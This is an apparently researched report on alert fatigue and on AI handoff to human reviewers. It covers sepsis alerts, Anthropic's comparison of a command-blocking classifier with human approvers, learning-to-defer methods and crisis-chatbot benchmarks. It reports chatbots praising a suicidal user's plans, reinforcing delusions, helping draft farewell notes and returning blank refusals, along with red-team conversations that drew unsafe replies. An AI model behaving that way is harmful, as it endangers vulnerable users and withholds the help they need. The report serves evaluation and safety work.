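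Even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although there were 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy.

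### The Epic sepsis model

Michigan's alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a detector sold by Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it in 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported its performance during 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic medical centre.

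Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have to examine about eight to find one case.

Doctors learned less from the alerts than even that 12% suggests, because they were already treating many of the patients. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

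Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. One of them, Karandeep Singh, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

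| | First version, Michigan | Second version, four health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60%, chosen by the researchers |
| Precision | 12% | 13% to 26% |
| Share of patients flagged | 18% | about 5% to 19% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version is clearly better. At the same 60% sensitivity and in the same hospitals, the first version's precision was only 7% to 14%. But Michigan's nurses might hardly notice the difference. At this setting, the new model would flag about 19% of their patients, and 87% of those flags would be wrong, much as before. The improvement is in the number of sepsis cases it catches. (This comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included more emergency patients.)

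Precision is much lower when each score is counted separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three Boston-area hospitals, without adjusting it to the hospitals' patients. About 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4% of high scores preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. If every high score set off an alert, nurses would get about 24 false alerts for every true one.

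As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still used the first. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In the experiment, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into each paid tester's session. It also measured how auto mode's detector, which the company calls a classifier, judged the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

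| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped very little, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

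Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more approval requests blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's performance did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Real users also seem to tire of the requests. They approve 97% of them, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets virtually any command run without approval.

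The experiment probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Because the experiment only counted responses to dangerous commands, it can't show whether the classifier blocked more harmless ones than the testers did. These limits could account for part of the gap, but the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers.

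Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. A plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a change, while most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Still, users reviewing a plan only have to judge whether it matches what they want done, which they know better than the software does. To review a command, they have to spot a technical danger, and the classifier was far better at that. This is another reason to leave routine commands to software and ask people only about their intentions.

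Approval prompts can also make a company think it is safer than it is. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that people do worse with an automated aid than without one if it is less than about 70% reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

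Almost every detector of rare dangers seems to fail this standard. The detector for the invented chatbot has a precision of 4.3%. To reach 70% while still flagging 450 real cases, it would have to cut its false alarms from 9,995 a day to about 193, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%.

But reliability in these studies differs from precision. An aid with 75% reliability flags about 75% of real cases and 25% of harmless ones. The invented detector distinguishes them much better, flagging 90% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones, and its precision is low only because danger is so rare.

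The first Epic model does badly on both measures. It flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, which corresponds to a reliability of about 60% under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. The same calculation gives 73% to 84% for the second version, depending on the health system.

The 70% limit also assumes that a person could do the job unaided. Doctors and nurses examine their patients anyway, so a poor sepsis alert may distract them from something they would have noticed. But nobody could read all of the chatbot's million conversations, so without the detector, reviewers would find almost none of the 500 people in danger.

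People can also make too little use of a good aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if half the cases were real. Participants gained far less from the aid than they could have, and they combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

### Remedies for alert fatigue

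Sending reviewers fewer alerts can be worthwhile even if the detector then misses more cases. If the chatbot's reviewers dismissed 30% of the 450 real cases flagged at the original setting, they would act on 315. At the stricter setting, which flags 350 real cases, they would act on just as many if they dismissed only 10%. No one has tested whether raising precision from 4.3% to 26% would improve reviewers' attention that much, but the luggage experiment makes it plausible.

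Grouping alerts reduces interruptions but can hide an emergency. In the four health systems, silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule at the Boston hospitals, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms were suppressing later, correct alerts. A chatbot company could group all of a user's alerts into one case, but it should notify the reviewer again if the user becomes more specific about a plan.

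Some evidence from hospitals supports grading alerts by urgency. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that displayed warnings at three levels of severity with one that displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The highest grade will also lose its effect if too many alerts receive it.

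Researchers have studied planted test cases more thoroughly. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans and tell screeners afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find two different letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding 50 planted cases to 150 real ones raised the share of real targets students found from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter used in most of the planted cases. The share for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In an earlier experiment, planted cases did not help students find a letter that never appeared in them.

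False alarms hardly increased, but they were already very rare in such an easy task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted cases with blurred shapes that resembled tumours. The planted cases raised both the share of targets found and the number of false alarms. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial, but they compared planted cases with a system in which two people read every image, so the study doesn't show that planted cases are useless for a single reviewer.

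A crisis service that plants test cases would need realistic conversations covering many kinds of danger, including unusual ones. It would also have to reveal each test before the reviewer alerted anyone outside the company. Planting cases at the rate Becker's team used would increase review work by a third, so the chatbot would need about 193 reviewers instead of 145. Planting fewer cases might help less.

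The evidence for breaks and rotation is indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. Together with the decline during Anthropic's longer sessions, this suggests that reviewers should work in short stretches and alternate with other tasks, though neither study tested that schedule.

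Some misses are only slips. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond faster when targets are rare, and giving them a chance to correct their answers greatly reduces misses. Chen and Howe report that later experiments with harder searches did not find this benefit. It is still worth letting reviewers reopen a case they have just dismissed, because doing so takes little effort.

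Feedback on outcomes can make the problem worse. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report a target in studies that gave feedback after every case. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that this reluctance carried over into later rounds of judging skin lesions. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of cases had no clear effect, but that evidence came from a single publication.

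Feedback seems more useful when real cases are common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets, though it also increased false alarms. A company could therefore give reviewers immediate feedback on planted cases and tell them promptly about any real case they missed, but report routine false alarms only in an occasional summary.

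## Training a system to hand over

Designers can train a system to account for its reviewers' mistakes when it chooses which cases to hand over. A simpler system hands over the cases it is least sure about, which helps only if reviewers do better than the system on those cases.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that screens for melanoma. It is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. A doctor who can order further tests, however, may be worth consulting even when the program is fairly confident.

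### The rule for deferring

Madras and colleagues' alternative, learning to defer, trains a system to choose between deciding a case itself and giving it to a person, based partly on how well that person decides such cases. It replaces the fixed penalty for review in Chow's rule with the person's expected loss on the case. The two methods are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

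Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the system and the person together. In the simplest version, a wrong decision costs 1, whoever makes it, and asking the person adds a further cost. The expected loss is therefore:

- the system's error rate, if the system decides
- the person's error rate plus the cost of asking, if the person decides

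The system should choose whichever is smaller. Suppose it gets 20% of a certain type of case wrong, and asking costs 0.05.

| Reviewer | Loss if the system decides | Loss if the reviewer decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, 10% errors | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | Hand over |
| Tired, 18% errors | 0.20 | 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 | Let the system decide |

The tired reviewer still makes fewer mistakes than the system, but prevents only one mistake in every 50 reviews, while the rested reviewer prevents one in every 10. Each review counts as 0.05 of a mistake, so preventing one mistake justifies at most 20 reviews, and only the rested reviewer meets that limit. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the designers can weight them as in the earlier cost rule.

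To apply this rule, a system has to estimate both error rates for each new case. Mozannar and Sontag show that the obvious method, training one model to classify cases and another to predict when the person will be right, then comparing their estimates, can fail. To adapt their example, suppose reviewers judge adults' messages well and teenagers' messages badly, and the two groups express danger so differently that a simple classifier can't fit both. A classifier trained on everyone's messages will be mediocre for both groups. The system would do better if the classifier were trained to fit teenagers' messages and the reviewers handled the adults' messages.

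One way to train the classifier and the hand-over decision together is to add "hand over" to the classifier's possible answers. Training always rewards the correct label, and also rewards "hand over" on examples the person got right. This method was tested on photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who was always right about five kinds and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% when the classifier and the hand-over decision were trained separately.

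Joint training's advantage nearly disappeared in a test on 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive. With a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African American English, joint training gave 92.9% accuracy and separate training 92.4%. The classifier alone had a false-alarm rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. Adding a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups widened the gap to 45 points under separate training, and joint training did not significantly reduce it. A company therefore has to measure false alarms for the whole system, even if its reviewers are equally accurate on every group.

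According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), joint training also leaves the classifier weakest on the cases it is trained to hand to people. If those people are off sick, the classifier has to decide those cases itself. A crisis service that is short of staff at 3 a.m. therefore has a good reason to train the two parts separately.

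### Limited staff with different skills

With several reviewers, choosing the best person for each case in turn can waste the strongest one. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case, and their chances of getting it wrong are:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Case 2 | 10% | 40% |

Ana is better at case 1, but giving it to her leaves case 2 to Ben, and the expected number of mistakes is then 0.45. Swapping the cases reduces it to 0.20.

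Alves and colleagues built a system that makes this calculation for a batch of cases. One model estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, and a solver then finds the best assignment within each expert's daily limit. Earlier methods generally needed every expert's opinion on every training case, but this one needs only one opinion per case. In a simulation of bank fraud with nine invented analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an earlier method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts' errors followed a formula, and real people's errors may be harder to predict.

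Such a system may also send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate will then look worse than her colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh training data.

The penalty for asking also changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay that each handoff causes for later ones, so its system hands over fewer cases as the queue grows. In the example above, if a backlog raised the penalty from 0.05 to 0.12, even the rested reviewer's total would be 0.22, and the system should decide for itself. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy improves with practice and then declines with fatigue, so each handoff affects how well the reviewer will judge the next case.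 The accompanying benchmark simulates fatigue on sets of images, so a company would still have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

### Training on the benefit of help

A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody steps in, but a handoff is worthwhile only if stepping in changes the outcome. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this distinction matters for AI agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each task to a chosen point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They then trained two versions of a monitor on the same data, one to predict whether the agent would fail and the other to predict the value of a handoff.

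The monitor's choices fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 in the version that predicted failure and 0.09 in the version that predicted the handoff's value. Among situations with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46%, while quitting was best in 48% because even the expert could no longer rescue the task. Calibrating the risk score can't separate these two groups because it doesn't change the order of the cases.

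In a final test on 300 new tasks, the monitors could hand tasks over to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. A monitor trained on the value of a handoff did so in 35% of them, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A monitor that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of the tasks succeeded.

This is strong evidence for training on the benefit of help, at least where that benefit varies from case to case. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. The method is harder to apply to people, because nobody can replay a crisis to see what a different response would have achieved. If a counsellor is unlikely to help a user, the system should also look for a different responder rather than quit.

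### Missing and misleading labels

Most of the training data for a handoff system comes from cases that someone has already examined. On the invented chatbot, reviewers open 10,445 conversations a day. The other 989,555, including the 50 real cases that the detector misses, get no label. Child-maltreatment hotlines have the same problem because they learn the outcome only when a worker decides that a call needs investigation (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn that standard statistical corrections often fail to fix it (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018).

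The gap can persist because a system that happens to be right about the first few cases of some kind may stop handing them over, and then it never receives the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues address this with a system that estimates its own accuracy at close to the lowest level consistent with the evidence so far, so it keeps handing over unfamiliar kinds of case.

The cautious method was tested on maths and medical exam questions. A language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. On the medical questions, the score was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. Across 100,000 simulated questions, a policy that treated the score as the true probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times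 as much avoidable loss as the best version of the cautious method. The method's main limitation is that it assumes the expert is always right.

Differences between reviewers can also make up for some of the missing labels. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that another reviewer might have labelled a case that one left unlabelled. This helps only if the reviewers get similar cases, and it provides no information about conversations that no reviewer opens. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' judgement as the label where they consistently agree, but this fails if they all make the same mistake.

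Experts may not agree at all when they judge replies about suicide. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and the usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities, including safety, keeping the user engaged, and the user's culture.

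When psychiatrists rate the same reply differently, the usual remedy is to average their ratings. But if one gives it 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, a rating neither of them chose. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the separate ratings and training on the disagreement. The system must still either hand over a case or not, so someone has to decide whether one worried psychiatrist out of three is enough for a handover.

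Experts may disagree less when asked more specific questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a purpose-built scoring guide to rate simulated conversations about suicide, and their ratings were generally consistent. In both studies, experts judged the chatbot's behaviour, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well experts would agree on whether a user is in danger.

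Another problem is that successful help removes the evidence that the danger was real. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can prescribe preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays healthy and the prediction looks wrong.

Suppose that all 500 people in danger on the invented chatbot would attempt suicide without help, and that counsellors prevent 300 attempts among the 450 whom the detector flags. The records will show 150 attempts among flagged users and 50 among the rest. The detector's sensitivity will appear to be 75% instead of 90%, and its precision 1.4% instead of 4.3%. Retraining the detector on these records will teach it that the 300 conversations after which counsellors prevented an attempt were harmless.

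Withholding some alerts at random would show what happens without help, but would leave people in danger. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the help prevented and add them back. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a related approach, which trains the model to predict what would happen under a specified treatment.

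Both approaches depend on knowing how well the help works, and few studies of crisis lines have had a proper control group. Ansari and colleagues' method also allows only one prediction per person, whereas a chatbot may score the same user many times. A company could instead train on reviewers' judgements of the danger when the case arrived, which later help can't change. But reviewers can be wrong, and they may disagree as much as the psychiatrists did.

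### Teaching a language model to ask for help

Developers can use a written policy, examples or rewards to teach a language model when to ask for help or refer a user to someone else. In Constitutional AI, one of the training methods that Jafari and colleagues discuss, a model uses principles written by people to improve its own answers. One principle might be to offer a helpline whenever a user mentions a plan to end their life. Rules like this work best when the trigger is easy to recognise. With a rule such as "ask when unsure", the model has to judge how sure it is and how sure it needs to be.

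Models differ widely in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without a person. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight models, none of them among today's best, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and spotting toxic comments. Each model received an estimate of its prediction's accuracy, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the estimated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A company that switched between these two models could see its handoffs rise or fall sharply without changing its policy.

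Written instructions corrected this only partly. The researchers told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so they should have escalated whenever accuracy was below 75%. The instruction barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which made the right choice 62% of the time without it and 64% with it. When the model also reasoned step by step, the figure rose to 79%.

Training on worked examples did much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But without a stated accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%. Because the model had not learned how reliable its own predictions were, a crisis chatbot trained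 this way would still need a calibrated detector to supply the probability.

In reward-based training, the developer scores the model's behaviour, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores have to penalise both missed cases and needless referrals. For example, the invented chatbot might lose 200 points for each person it misses and 1 point for each needless referral.

| Policy | Points lost if only misses count | Points lost if only needless referrals count | Points lost if both count |
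|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 0 | 999,500 | 999,500 |
| Refer nobody | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Refer users the detector flags | 10,000 | 9,995 | 19,995 |

The detector's policy is best only if both misses and needless referrals count. If only misses count, it is best to refer all million conversations, and if only needless referrals count, it is best to refer none.

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) uses rewards to train models on questions, some of which lack essential information. The model gains 0.5 points for asking when information is missing and loses 0.5 for asking unnecessarily. A reward and penalty of equal size may suit ordinary questions, but they would be a poor choice for crises.

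The model also earns the 0.5 points whether or not its final answer is correct, so the reward does little to encourage good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore uses separate rewards for asking at the right time and for how much the reply helps. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes an assistant that receives the penalty for asking along with each request and learns to adjust to it. A company could raise that penalty when reviewers are busy to make the model ask less often, without retraining it.

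Even well-chosen penalties can go wrong if a company trains the model on its own records. Reviewers see every referral, so the model loses a point for each needless one, but most misses are never discovered and so bring no penalty. If the company discovered only one miss in ten, the effective penalty for a miss would fall from 200 points to 20. The model would then learn to refer users only when the probability of danger was above 4.8%, instead of the 0.5% the company intended.

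## Testing a handoff policy before use

A chatbot that has learned the wrong handoff threshold from its company's records may still write sensible replies, so its developers could easily overlook the mistake. They will catch it in testing only if they count missed cases and needless handoffs separately.

### Five measures

A test of a handoff policy needs five measures. The results in this table are invented.

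| Measure | What the team counts | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Dangerous conversations that the system identifies as dangerous | 180 of 200 |
| Deciding to hand over | Recognised cases in which the system offers or starts a handoff | 153 of 180 |
| Naming the right recipient | Handoffs to someone who can help with this danger, in this country, at this hour | 130 of 153 |
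| Completing the transfer | Users who reach that person | 65 of 130 |
| Leaving harmless cases alone | Harmless conversations that the system hands over anyway | 10 of 1,000 |

A team that published only the first result would report that its chatbot detects 90% of dangers, although only 65 of the 200 people, about a third, reached anyone. The team can also use the separate counts to decide what to improve first. The detector missed 20 people and the final step lost 65, so shorter waits or a simpler transfer could help more people than a better detector.

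False alarms need their own set of conversations, because a system that hands over everyone gets full marks on dangerous cases.

### DistressBench

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, produced the research Nix reported on, about chatbots that spot distress but often fail to refer people to help. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

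Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance, such as giving the number of the 988 Lifeline. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with each other.

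The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Models did best on criteria that only required them to avoid doing something wrong. The median model met 98% of the criteria on not moralising and 95% of those on avoiding harm, but only 70% of those on directing the user to help and 46% of those on calming the situation.

The most quoted result is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

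It would be wrong to conclude that a third of these users got no referral. A model could fail by recommending a therapist when the clinician had asked for a specific crisis line. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures more closely:

| What the model offered | Share of the 200 failures |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82% |
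| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route that matched the level of risk | 8% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If this sample is typical, models failed to offer a route to human help in only about 2% of the conversations they had fully recognised as crises (5.5% of 35.3%). Most failures were therefore in the kind of help the model named and how specific it was, rather than in whether it offered any.

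The result also looks worse because the judges scored only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, an earlier reply included a way to get help but the last one did not. A user can scroll back to an earlier message, though someone in crisis might not think to.

### Wrong numbers and harmful replies

Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 mental health chatbots in 2025. According to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app company's survey of published tests, none met the full standard for responding to a crisis. Scienceline reported that 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. When told "I think I will do it", one chatbot praised the user's determination and asked about their plans.

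At most five of the 29 chatbots gave a suitable number on the first attempt. A test that checked only whether a reply contained a phone number would have passed another 18.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public datasets, each presented without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). On a sample, its scores were within one point of two experts' scores 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the experts themselves.

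| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis, so a team should report them separately for each kind of danger.

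GPT-4o mini scored its own replies as well as those of the other four models, which might have biased the results, but it gave its own the lowest average. All the models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information about methods. They sometimes gave a neutral factual answer to a message that a model could correctly label as a sign of crisis. This is further evidence that a team should test recognition and action separately.

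*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal and talks with a chatbot, and another rates the chatbot's side of the conversation. The scoring guide has separate ratings for detecting a risk, asking about it directly, and guiding the user to human care. It also covers how supportive the chatbot is and whether it is honest about being an AI.

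*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared a language model's ratings of 90 conversations with clinicians' ratings. In the conversations, ten invented users talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

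Those figures describe the raters. For the chatbots, Rein and colleagues cite a later study in which Kate Bentley and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care. The scoring is strict. In the version the clinicians checked, one serious fault determined the whole rating for that part of the guide. Even so, models recognised danger better than they directed people to help on both VERA-MH and DistressBench, which use different conversations and judges.

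### Newer versions

GPT-4o was released in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran the broadest retest. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026.

The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often arose when the user presented the danger as a practical task. For example, some recent models would still help the user write a farewell note to their family.

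A newer version of a model can be less safe than the one before it. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran a set of ten prompts about suicide and self-harm 100 times on each model. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. On an easier published test, all three models gave safe replies every time. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a competing mental health chatbot, but Ash isn't part of this comparison of OpenAI models.

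In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than version 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points higher than Fable 5, but only because Fable 5 more often returned no reply. On conversations both models answered, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse.

A refusal also shouldn't count as a safe response, because a test scored that way would have passed every blank reply from Fable 5. The model returned nothing in 34% of attempts at conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway they had used to reach the model. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when someone expresses suicidal thoughts may discourage them from seeking help.

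Researchers usually test models through the developer API, without the rest of the app. Transluce had access to both the API and the apps, and found that the apps were not generally safer, except that they showed banners with crisis resources. A company should still test its finished product, because its banner, detector and reviewers are part of the handoff.

### Why single messages overstate safety

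People in danger don't always say so in one message, so a test made up of single messages will leave out some cases. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the chatbot Ash who had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, in which black meant intense thoughts and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety detector missed the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

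Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another test with longer conversations, for which fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. In a related test, the models missed signs of eating disorders that users presented as dieting or fitness.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation continues, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. Models in DistressBench met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-message conversations and 68.5% in longer ones. The gap is weak evidence of this effect, because nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages and they may have been harder.

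Rein and colleagues also collected 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to draw unsafe replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure, in 15 conversations, was that the model went along with a user in crisis. The test covered only one small model, and ordinary users would probably see fewer failures because they wouldn't be trying to cause them. The results also don't show at what point in a conversation the safeguards failed. Clinicians rated the safety of each reply in shorter conversations, but they agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance.

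Even safeguards that never weaken are more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation than in a short one. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being unsafe, a single-message test would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, but 18% of conversations with 40 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages would flag about 4% of harmless conversations with 40 messages.

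### Weak points of the tests

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Clinicians gave the VERA-MH conversations mixed ratings for realism. In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user can't become calmer after a good reply or angrier after a bad one. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations. Other testers would need the companies' help to do the same.

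Simulations can also make a system look worse than it is. Stamatis and colleagues found far more failures on published tests than in real conversations with Ash. This is partly because test writers choose prompts likely to cause trouble. A failure rate on such prompts therefore can't predict how many users will receive a bad reply.

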